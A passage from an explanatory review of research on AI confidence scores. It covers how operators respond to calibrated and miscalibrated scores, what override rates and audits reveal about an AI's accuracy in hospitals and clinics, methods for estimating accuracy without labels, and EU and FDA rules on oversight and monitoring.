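| Right | Low | At least four in five of those who had been wrong stayed wrong |

Over the whole experiment, the high and low labels were almost useless, since 8 were accurate and 7 were misleading. Someone who knew this would have ignored them, but the researchers describe no feedback on the right answers, so participants had no way of knowing.

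The 20-point and 2-point figures come from different puzzles, which all participants solved in the same order, so some of the gap may be due to the puzzles themselves. The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels and can make errors by doing so. Because no group received the advice without labels, it cannot show whether people would have done better with the advice alone.

Fregosi and colleagues also suggest that participants sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated advice with matching labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation is that participants could have judged some of the advice by checking it, since the right answer to a logic puzzle is often easier to recognise than to find. The label had a much larger effect on the ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence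 advice.

### Do people notice a misleading score?

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. Participants identified photographs as showing New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people did correctly about 65% of the time without AI help. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs for every participant, but its average confidence score was 60% for some, 70% for others and 80% for the rest. After 10 practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then judged 30 more photographs.

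In one experiment, 126 people received no feedback. Only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Guessing among the three options would have given about 14 correct answers in each group. Most participants thought the scores were accurate.

The scores still affected what participants did. They adopted the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time, the well calibrated AI's 57% of the time and the underconfident AI's 40% of the time, although all three were equally accurate. By the researchers' measure, people misused wrong advice in 41% of cases with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well calibrated one.

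To help another 126 people spot the problem, the researchers told them before practice whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and explained what this meant. Participants then saw whether each practice answer was right, followed by the AI's overall accuracy. Most now recognised a misleading score, but their decisions improved little.

| AI's average score | Recognised the bias, without help | Recognised the bias, with help | Gain in accuracy, without help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
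|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

These participants became warier of the AI as a whole instead of correcting its scores, although someone who knows that every score is 10 points too high can in principle subtract 10 and lose nothing. With the overconfident AI, they accepted wrong advice less often than participants without help but rejected right advice more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They also rated its predictions as less accurate, although the accuracy had not changed.

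The wording of the warning may have led some people to reject the overconfident AI's advice, but a general loss of trust fits the results for both AIs better. The warning gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an average score of 80% would get 60%, below their own likely accuracy, and would reject the advice. For the underconfident AI, the example was an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which should have made people much more willing to accept its advice. They adopted it 45% of the time, compared with 40% without help, a difference that could be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that people see an overconfident partner as arrogant and an underconfident one as lacking in skill.

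### Learning to correct the score

People can learn to correct a biased score if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common, along with its confidence score. Participants judged only whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the score was the only useful evidence. The AI was right half the time, and after each of 50 trials participants learned whether they had judged it correctly.

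| Type of score | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model that has two changing quantities, baseline trust b and sensitivity to the score w. If the AI reports a score c, the participant's belief v that it is right is given by:

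log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. At the start, participants averaged about b = 0.6 and w = 0.7, so a typical participant treated a score of 50% as about 65% and a score of 10% as about 29%. After each trial, the model compares the outcome g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with v, and adjusts both quantities by a fraction of the error:

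b changes by α_b × (g − v)

w changes by α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

Suppose this typical participant sees a score of 90% from the overconfident AI, thinks the AI is about 89% likely to be right, and then learns that the answer was wrong. With the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for such errors (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to about 0.19 and w to about 0.60. The next time the AI reports 90%, the participant thinks it is about 82% likely to be right. One confident error therefore reduces trust noticeably, mostly by lowering it at every score rather than by making the participant less sensitive to differences between scores.

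By the end, participants had corrected most of the bias. The group averages imply that people with the overconfident AI believed it when its score was above roughly 66%, compared with an ideal cutoff of 73%. For people with the underconfident AI, the cutoff was about 29%, compared with an ideal of 27%.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Like everyone else, these participants began by assuming that higher confidence meant higher accuracy, but their sensitivity to the score ended near zero. They had noticed the score and came to ignore it after it repeatedly misled them.

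### How much feedback people had

The amount of feedback differed widely between these experiments, and it explains some of their disagreement.

| Experiment | Feedback on right answers | Could participants judge the case themselves? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | After every case | Yes | Reliance followed the score, accuracy did not change |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, 2023 | After every case | Yes | The display helped with the best AI and hurt with the worst |
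| Li and Steyvers, 2025 | After every case | Yes | Accuracy rose with discrimination |
| Fregosi and colleagues | None described | Yes | People followed matching and misleading labels |
| Li and colleagues, without help | None | Yes | Few people noticed a bias of 10 points |
| Li and colleagues, with help | On 10 practice cases, with a warning | Yes | Most people noticed the bias but did not gain from it |
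| Li and Steyvers, 2026 | After every case | No | Most people corrected a large bias |

Without feedback, people have little reason to doubt a score. Ten practice cases would not have helped much. An AI with an average score of 80% should be right on about 8 of them, and the overconfident AI was right on 7. A well calibrated AI would get 7 or fewer right about a third of the time, so participants who received help must have recognised the bias mainly because the researchers had told them about it.

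The participants who learned to correct the score had a much easier problem. Their overconfident AI's average score was nearly 20 points too high, but its scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. An output marked 50% was almost always wrong and one marked 90% was almost always right, so participants could learn a lot from each outcome. With real scores, the ranges for right and wrong answers overlap far more. Participants also had no opinion of their own to defend, because they couldn't form one from the dots.

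Feedback alone is also not enough. Participants in the 2023 photograph experiment saw the right answer 192 times, and the display still lowered their accuracy with the worst AI. They had to learn what the shades of green meant while also judging difficult photographs. The learning experiment shows that people can correct a score, but the photograph experiment better indicates how well they do so while working on the task themselves.

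### What competes with the score

An operator usually has reasons besides the confidence score to trust or distrust an output. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the influence of an AI's confidence, its stated accuracy (an overall figure such as 60%) and the accuracy people observed themselves. The AI's confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in how strongly participants believed its predictions. But it had no reliable effect on how often they acted on those predictions, by agreeing with the AI or switching to its answer, or on how much they said they trusted it. Stated accuracy had small but detectable effects on belief, agreement, switching and reported trust.

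In a quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Over 24 games, 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, an agent could answer without its team's permission, and the team lost points if the answer was wrong. Teams could prevent this by muting the agent. One team immediately asked to mute its agent after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting.

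On other questions, the players first agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, compared with 59% for an agent picked at random. A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave when they revised an answer. Players cited agreement between the agents in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, an explanation in 4.4% and a confidence score in 2.2%.

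Players may have used the scores without mentioning them, but Gor and colleagues also found that confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched answers. Players were sensible to disregard the scores, because when they went by them they were right only 52.3% of the time, although this figure rests on few decisions. Different developers had built the agents, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The players had already said nitrogen and kept their answer.

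Explanations sometimes outweighed the scores. In one case, an agent supported the players' own answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence and cited the wording of the question. A player preferred the citation, and the team switched to the right answer. Overall, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when explanations cited specific clues. But the researchers did not vary the explanations at random, and agents may have cited clues more often when they were right.

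People can also accept a bad answer because of its explanation. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations gave no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence alone, and that they made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In the quiz tournament, players took quotations and similar wording as signs of a good explanation, but how coherent the reasoning was gave a better indication of whether the answer was right.

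The players' most common reason for a decision was that the agents agreed with each other, and this was an excellent guide in the decisions where they cited it. But an agent that agreed with a player could mislead them. When one agent supported a player's wrong first answer and the other had the right one, the player failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

### The AI's confidence and the operator's own

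The cutoff rule assumes that operators compare the AI's confidence with an independent sense of their own accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that this sense may move towards the AI's score. Their 270 participants predicted incomes from census facts, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI that was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence score of 80%, and then 40 more alone. Each time, they stated their own confidence before seeing any advice.

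While participants worked with the AI, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations. Some of this change remained after they stopped working with the AI. The change did not differ detectably between participants who used the AI as an adviser, those who combined their answers with the AI's by a fixed rule and those who only watched it decide. Participants' accuracy did not change, so they had not become more confident by getting better at the task.

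Feedback weakened the effect. Participants who never learned the right answers shifted their confidence towards the AI's by about 0.5 standard deviations, and it stayed closer to the AI's when they worked alone again. Those who saw the right answer after every case shifted theirs by about 0.3 standard deviations, and once they were working alone, their confidence no longer differed reliably from where it had started.

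Every participant worked with an AI that had the same average confidence, and no group worked without an AI, so practice could explain some of the change. A stronger test would give some participants an AI with low average confidence and others an AI with high average confidence, then compare how the participants' own confidence changed.

If the drift is real, a confident AI could make people less willing to take its advice. Participants were right on about 64% of cases. Someone who knew this would accept a well calibrated AI answer marked 75% and be right 75% of the time. If their confidence had drifted up to 80%, they would keep their own answer and be right only 64% of the time. For people who began above 80%, moving towards the AI's confidence would reduce their overconfidence, but they would still be much more confident than their accuracy justified.

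## Why does this weaken confidence as a monitoring signal?

Operators' behaviour limits how well a confidence score helps them find individual errors and monitor the AI's overall accuracy. Operators catch fewer errors when they ignore the score than when they follow it, but even those who follow it faithfully can miss a serious decline in the AI's accuracy.

### When a score helps an operator catch errors

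A displayed score helps an operator catch errors only if four conditions hold at once.

To be useful for monitoring, a confidence score must separate right outputs from wrong ones in the setting where people use the AI. Most scores do this only moderately well, and a change of setting can make them more misleading. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, 2026) tested chest X-ray models on images from datasets they weren't trained on. The models' ability to distinguish patients with a disease from those without fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Recalibrating the scores on the original data barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE), but it raised the models' confidence in their wrong predictions for every combination of model and disease.

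The operator must also notice the score. In the dot experiments, participants may have paid no attention to the aid's ratings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI in the German breast-screening programme that tagged mammograms "normal" if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. Radiologists probably noticed the tags, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those without a tag, though the tagged ones may simply have been easier to read.

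An operator who notices the score must still weigh it correctly. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave it far too little weight, and the fact-checkers trusted their own research too much. Other people followed misleading labels, and few noticed when an AI's scores were too high.

Finally, the operator must do better than the AI on the low-scoring cases. Operators often don't, as happened with GPT-5-mini, because cases that are hard for an AI tend to be hard for people too. The fact-checkers succeeded because they could search the web for evidence.

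### Errors caught among 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and 80 of those errors are among the 200 cases with low scores, as with System B in the earlier example. An operator has time to review 200 cases and spots 80% of the errors in them. If the operator reviews the low-scoring cases, they catch 64 errors. If they choose 200 cases at random, those cases contain about 20 errors, and they catch about 16. An operator who used the score for half of the reviews and chose the rest at random would catch about 37.

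An operator must spot errors without rejecting too many correct outputs, because 120 of the 200 low-scoring outputs are correct. If each case has only two possible answers, rejecting an output means choosing the other answer. An operator who corrects 64 errors but wrongly rejects 20% of the correct outputs introduces 24 new errors, so accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. If the operator wrongly rejects 60% instead, the 72 new errors outnumber the 64 corrections, and the final decisions are slightly less accurate than if nobody had checked.

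Anyone who checks only low scores will miss the 20 errors with high scores. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term "error of omission" for a person's failure to act because an automated system gave no alert. A high score can have the same effect as a missing alert.

The German programme shows how many confident errors of this kind a good system might make, and they were rare enough there to do little harm. Radiologists still read the mammograms tagged "normal" and sent 8,032 of about 155,000 for further discussion. They found 20 cancers in that group, or one for every 400 discussions. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if radiologists had skipped every mammogram with this tag, the programme would still have found about 17% more cancers than screening without AI.

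That can change if the AI meets new conditions. Suppose it now makes 100 extra errors, all with high scores:

| | Errors in 1,000 cases | Caught by reviewing the 200 low-scoring cases | Caught by reviewing 200 cases at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 64 | 16 |
| After the change | 200 | 64 | 32 |

An operator who reviews low-scoring cases finds as many errors as before and has no reason to suspect that the total has doubled. Reviewing cases at random catches fewer errors, but the number found doubles along with the total, so random checks are the better way to learn how many errors there are.

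### What an override rate can reveal

If an AI gets worse, operators should override it more often, so a rising override rate looks like a warning that takes no extra work to collect.

Its value depends on how well operators tell wrong outputs from right ones. Suppose a share e of outputs is wrong, and operators override wrong outputs with probability a and right ones with probability b. The override rate is then:

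e × a + (1 − e) × b = b + e × (a − b)

A change in the error rate therefore affects the override rate only in proportion to a − b. Consider what happens when errors double from 10% to 20% of outputs:

| Operators | a | b | Override rate at 10% errors | Override rate at 20% errors | Outputs needed before and after to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at spotting errors | 0.80 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 20% | About 375 |
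| Poor at spotting errors | 0.15 | 0.10 | 10.5% | 11% | About 60,000 |

The last column gives the number of outputs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard 5% significance test. If operators are poor at spotting errors, a small clinic might take years to collect that many.

An organisation that knew a and b could calculate the error rate from the override rate, as e = (override rate − b) / (a − b). When a and b are close together, small mistakes in estimating them can change the result a lot. With a at 0.15, b at 0.10 and an override rate of 11%, the calculated error rate is 20%. If b were 0.09, it would be 33%, and if b were 0.11, it would be zero.

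Operators' behavior can also change, whether or not the AI's accuracy does. Suppose the AI's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but operators have grown complacent and a has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. If b is still 0.05, the override rate barely changes, from 12.5% to 12%, despite the decline in the AI's accuracy.

Operators who follow the score closely don't solve this problem. Suppose an operator rejects every low-scoring output from System B and accepts the rest. The operator rejects 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and 120 of the 900 right ones, so a is 0.8, b is about 0.13, and the override rate is 20%. But that 20% is just the share of outputs with low scores, which software could count without an operator. If the AI then makes 100 more errors, all with high scores, a falls to 0.4 but the override rate stays at 20%. Overrides add information about the AI's accuracy only when operators have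 some evidence of their own and are willing to act on it.

### Override rates from hospitals and clinics

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new scoring method cut the override rate for AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%, but no operator made these overrides. Yu and colleagues applied a formula to 6,689 hospital records from 2001 to 2012. The formula combined the AI's stated confidence, the length of its diagnosis and the similarity of that diagnosis to the one already in the record. When the total fell below a threshold, they counted an override. The rate fell because they adjusted the formula and its thresholds. The formula also produced their finding that 99.3% of low-confidence diagnoses led to overrides, so that figure does not show how clinicians respond to a low score.

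Override rates from everyday care can be just as hard to interpret. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts and warns that overriding can become a habit. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Most often, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. None of these reasons means that the alert was wrong. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises managers not to rely on a single override rate, since an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision.

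Radiologists in the German screening programme used AI in routine practice. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (52%). The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. As in the Swedish trial, the rejections alone do not show how often the radiologists were right. The rate also covers only cases in which the radiologist had already judged the mammogram normal, so it is weak evidence of how often radiologists would override the AI in general.

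Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, found a way to separate changes in its staff from changes in its AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes Penda's tool, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked clinicians' notes, tests, diagnoses and treatments during visits. It displayed green, yellow or red to show how serious a problem it had detected, not how confident it was. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one red warning remained at the end. For half of the clinicians, the tool ran in the background without showing them anything.

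At first, clinicians left 35–40% of visits in red whether or not they saw the warnings, so the warnings were making little difference. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the others, so those who saw the warnings had clearly changed how they responded. But Korom and colleagues point out that a high rate could mean that clinicians had not seen the warnings, had not read them or had decided against acting on them, and the rate alone does not show which of these happened.

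Sometimes the cause is trivial. Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in the United States click to accept the outputs of some AI tools, reject them or send them back for correction. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, investigated a sudden rise in these clicks for one tool and traced it to a new user who had been clicking on the wrong tool's results.

A steady trend can be ambiguous too. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject AI findings on old chest X-rays, in 10 sessions over three months. Acceptance rose at one trust and stayed stable at the other. The makers of the AI tools did not update them during the study, so the rise probably came from a change in the readers, not the tools. Luis and colleagues suggest that automation bias, a tendency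 to rely on the AI too much, was growing. But acceptance would also rise if the readers learned that the AI was usually right, and the study did not measure the AI's accuracy.

Researchers can estimate a and b from experiments where they know the right answers. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed photographs of the ear before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They adopted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 379 of the diagnoses they adopted were right. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was right in 33 and wrong in 71. The AI may have been right or wrong in those 71 cases, so across the 499 cases clinicians rejected between 67% and 87% of its wrong diagnoses and at most 16% of its right ones. Their rejections were therefore quite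 informative, at least when they had disagreed with the AI from the start.

Operators cannot be expected to override an error they would have made themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an AI made a wrong suggestion in 51 consultations, and the physician gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). Physicians who could not see the AI's suggestions made the same error as the AI in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference could be due to chance, so much of the agreement may have come from shared mistakes rather than reliance on the AI. Shared mistakes lower *a* whether or not anyone looks at the score.

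Operators also reject correct outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), endoscopists watching videos of the oesophagus disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of their decisions. Experience also affects how often operators are right when they disagree with the AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements and junior residents in 33%. A hospital's override rate could therefore change because of a new staff rota, and the same number of overrides would indicate more AI errors if consultants had made them than if junior residents had.

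### When fewer people say "I don't know"

Operators can also reveal a problem by admitting they are unsure. A clerk who cannot tell whether an AI's answer is right may ask a colleague, and a sudden increase in such requests could suggest that the AI is handling unfamiliar cases. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that AI advice can almost eliminate these admissions, even when the advice is wrong.

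In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer any question. Some could also consult an AI, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows how often participants declined.

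| Experiment | No money at stake, without AI | No money at stake, with AI | Money at stake, without AI | Money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised participants' average confidence from about 30 to 76. With money at stake, participants consulted the AI slightly less and were right more often, but those who could use it still lost about 6 cents per question on average, so they would have done better by declining every time.

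In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask for advice. In the last, the advice appeared automatically, and participants were just as reluctant to say they did not know. The last setup resembles many workplaces, where an AI's output is on the screen before the operator has formed an opinion.

The questions were about trivia, which people might reasonably expect an AI to know, and the researchers deliberately chose an AI that would fail. Professionals who are responsible for a decision may be more willing to admit doubt. The experiments also did not vary the AI's confidence, and a low score might have made participants more cautious. They still show that when people express no doubt about an AI's outputs, this is weak evidence that the outputs are right.

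### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

The main counterargument is that a score can be useful even if no operator looks at it. Software can record every score and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. This avoids underweighting, overconfidence and complacency, and it can work before anyone knows which outputs were right.

The simplest method is to average the scores. If they are calibrated, the average equals the AI's accuracy. System B gives 20% of its outputs a score of 60% and the other 80% a score of 97.5%, so its average is 90%. If cases get harder and the share scoring 60% rises to 40%, the average falls to 82.5%. Accuracy falls to the same level, provided that the scores stay calibrated.

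*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced another method, average thresholded confidence. The analyst starts with cases whose right answers are known. If the AI is right on 90% of them, the analyst finds the score below which 10% of them fall, say 62%. If 18% of new outputs score below 62%, the analyst estimates that the AI is now right 82% of the time. The method assumes only that the number of low scores rises and falls with the number of errors, not that every low-scoring output is wrong. In tests on images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

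Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of change, because the same new data can be consistent with different levels of accuracy. Suppose an AI reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray contains a shadow. At first, 25% of patients have pneumonia, and shadows appear on the X-rays of 90% of those patients and 30% of the others. The AI is right 75% of the time, and its calibrated scores average 75%.

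Later, the share of X-rays with shadows rises from 45% to 60%, and the average score falls to 68%. If half of the patients with shadows still have pneumonia, accuracy has also fallen to 68%. But if an outbreak has doubled the share of patients with pneumonia to 50%, accuracy has risen to 80%. The X-rays, outputs and scores are the same in both cases, so software that uses only this data cannot determine whether accuracy rose or fell.

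*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with two methods that use the input data instead of confidence scores. The AI in the study predicted which customers of a music streaming service would cancel. One method assumes the customers have changed, and gives more weight to past customers who resemble the new ones. The other assumes the customers are the same but the company's computers have recorded them differently. The table shows the average error in each method's estimate of the AI's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

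| What had changed | Assuming no change in performance | Assuming that customers changed | Assuming that the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers used the service less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased some activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was correct. When both changes occurred together, the best estimate came from assuming that nothing had happened.

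Some changes don't show up in the inputs. For example, a fraudster may learn to make stolen-card purchases look exactly like ordinary ones, so that the AI approves them with high confidence. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) simulated several kinds of change in a dataset of about 590,000 transactions. A monitor that combined several indirect signs detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only how the inputs related to fraud. Solozobov adds that estimates based on confidence usually become too optimistic in these conditions, because the scores lose their calibration as the AI gets worse.

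Still, recent methods have made the estimates more accurate for other kinds of change. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) recalibrate the scores separately for each category, because AIs tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones. In tests on 197 changes to image data, most of them artificial distortions of everyday photographs, averaging the raw scores consistently overstated the AI's performance. Their best combination of methods estimated accuracy with an average error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method.

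Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. The same combination had an average error of 15.8 points when it estimated sensitivity, the share of cases in a category that the AI correctly identifies. A hospital might therefore estimate its AI's overall accuracy well but still misjudge how many melanomas it misses.

A language model's confidence scores can also change while its answers stay the same. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports that rewording the request for confidence, without changing its meaning, can shift the scores enough to change decisions that depend on a threshold. A company that edits its prompt could therefore trigger or silence an alarm without any change in accuracy. The paper recommends using confidence as a reason to seek outside verification, not as evidence that an answer is true.

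Automated monitoring is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and finds some problems early. At the Mayo Clinic, simple weekly counts showed that two tools had stopped receiving images, one because the description attached to the scans had changed. Confidence scores could not have shown this because the tools had produced no outputs to score.

### Checking a sample against known outcomes

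An audit compares a sample of outputs with the right answers. It requires no assumption about how the data have changed, and it works whether operators use the score, ignore it or follow it blindly. If an AI's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, auditing about 200 random outputs before the change and 200 after gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting it from the override rates of operators who are poor at spotting errors would require about 60,000 outputs.

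The sample must include outputs with high scores. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that if hospitals let an AI report normal X-rays by itself, radiologists should still report a random selection of them. Such checks leave less time for doubtful cases, but the loss can be modest. In the example of 1,000 cases, an operator who reviewed 150 low-scoring cases and a random 50 of the others would catch about 50 errors, compared with 64 if they reviewed only low-scoring cases.

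Detecting a change in the rate of rare errors requires much larger samples. If the rate rose from 0.5% to 1%, detecting the increase would take about 4,700 outputs from before the change and as many from after it. The right answers may also arrive late. A bank may wait weeks for a customer to report fraud and months to learn that a borrower has defaulted, while the AI continues to make decisions.

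In many fields, the "known" outcome is itself an expert's opinion. In the Nairobi study, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the AI's warnings. Clinicians who saw them made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The ratings also allowed Korom and colleagues, whose study OpenAI funded, to check what the tool's colours meant:

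| Aspect of care | Errors when the final colour was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours gave useful information about diagnosis and treatment but none about the choice of tests. A third of the treatments marked green contained an error, so anyone who reviewed only the red ones would have missed many errors. Only an audit that included green cases could have shown this. The error rates are approximate, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance.

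Knowing whether past answers were right can also improve the scores. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a language model's answer was right, using its existing confidence scores and whether it had answered similar questions correctly. The new estimates consistently outperformed the original scores. An organisation that audits its AI already has the data needed to do this.

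Even an AI system that has been tested on a large dataset before release needs later checks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough that they had to recalibrate the AI's threshold.

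### What official rules expect

The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight and performance monitoring as separate duties. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected performance, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, interpret its outputs correctly, and override or stop it. The article does not require a confidence score.

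Awareness of over-reliance may do little by itself to reduce it. When researchers told people that an AI was overconfident, most recognised the problem, but their decisions barely improved. The override rates from clinics also suggest that letting overseers reject outputs does not guarantee that their rejections will reveal a failing system.

Article 72 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so the final dates depend on the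 outcome of that amendment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that manufacturers that rely on performance monitoring to control risks describe their monitoring plans when they apply to sell a device. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect when it changes.

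Rules of this kind can require evidence that does not exist yet. Solozobov observes that the AI Act and similar rules for banks assume access to outcomes, although in lending and fraud detection outcomes may not be known until months after the decision. Until then, a provider has to rely on scores, overrides and other indirect signs, and may not know whether the AI's accuracy has already fallen.

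## Does showing the same uncertainty in another form work better?

Audits can show how accurate an AI is, but a better display might help operators decide what to do with each output. Changing the format of the number has helped little. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did about equally badly with five formats, and the fact-checkers did as well with three broad levels as with exact probabilities. Researchers have also tried bigger changes, such as having the AI express doubt in its own words, marking doubtful passages, showing the uncertainty as a picture and deliberately overstating the score.

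### Hedging in words

A language model can express doubt within its answer by using a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", and this wording strongly affects how much people rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used trivia questions, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". But phrases with nearly the same meaning can have very different effects. People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's".

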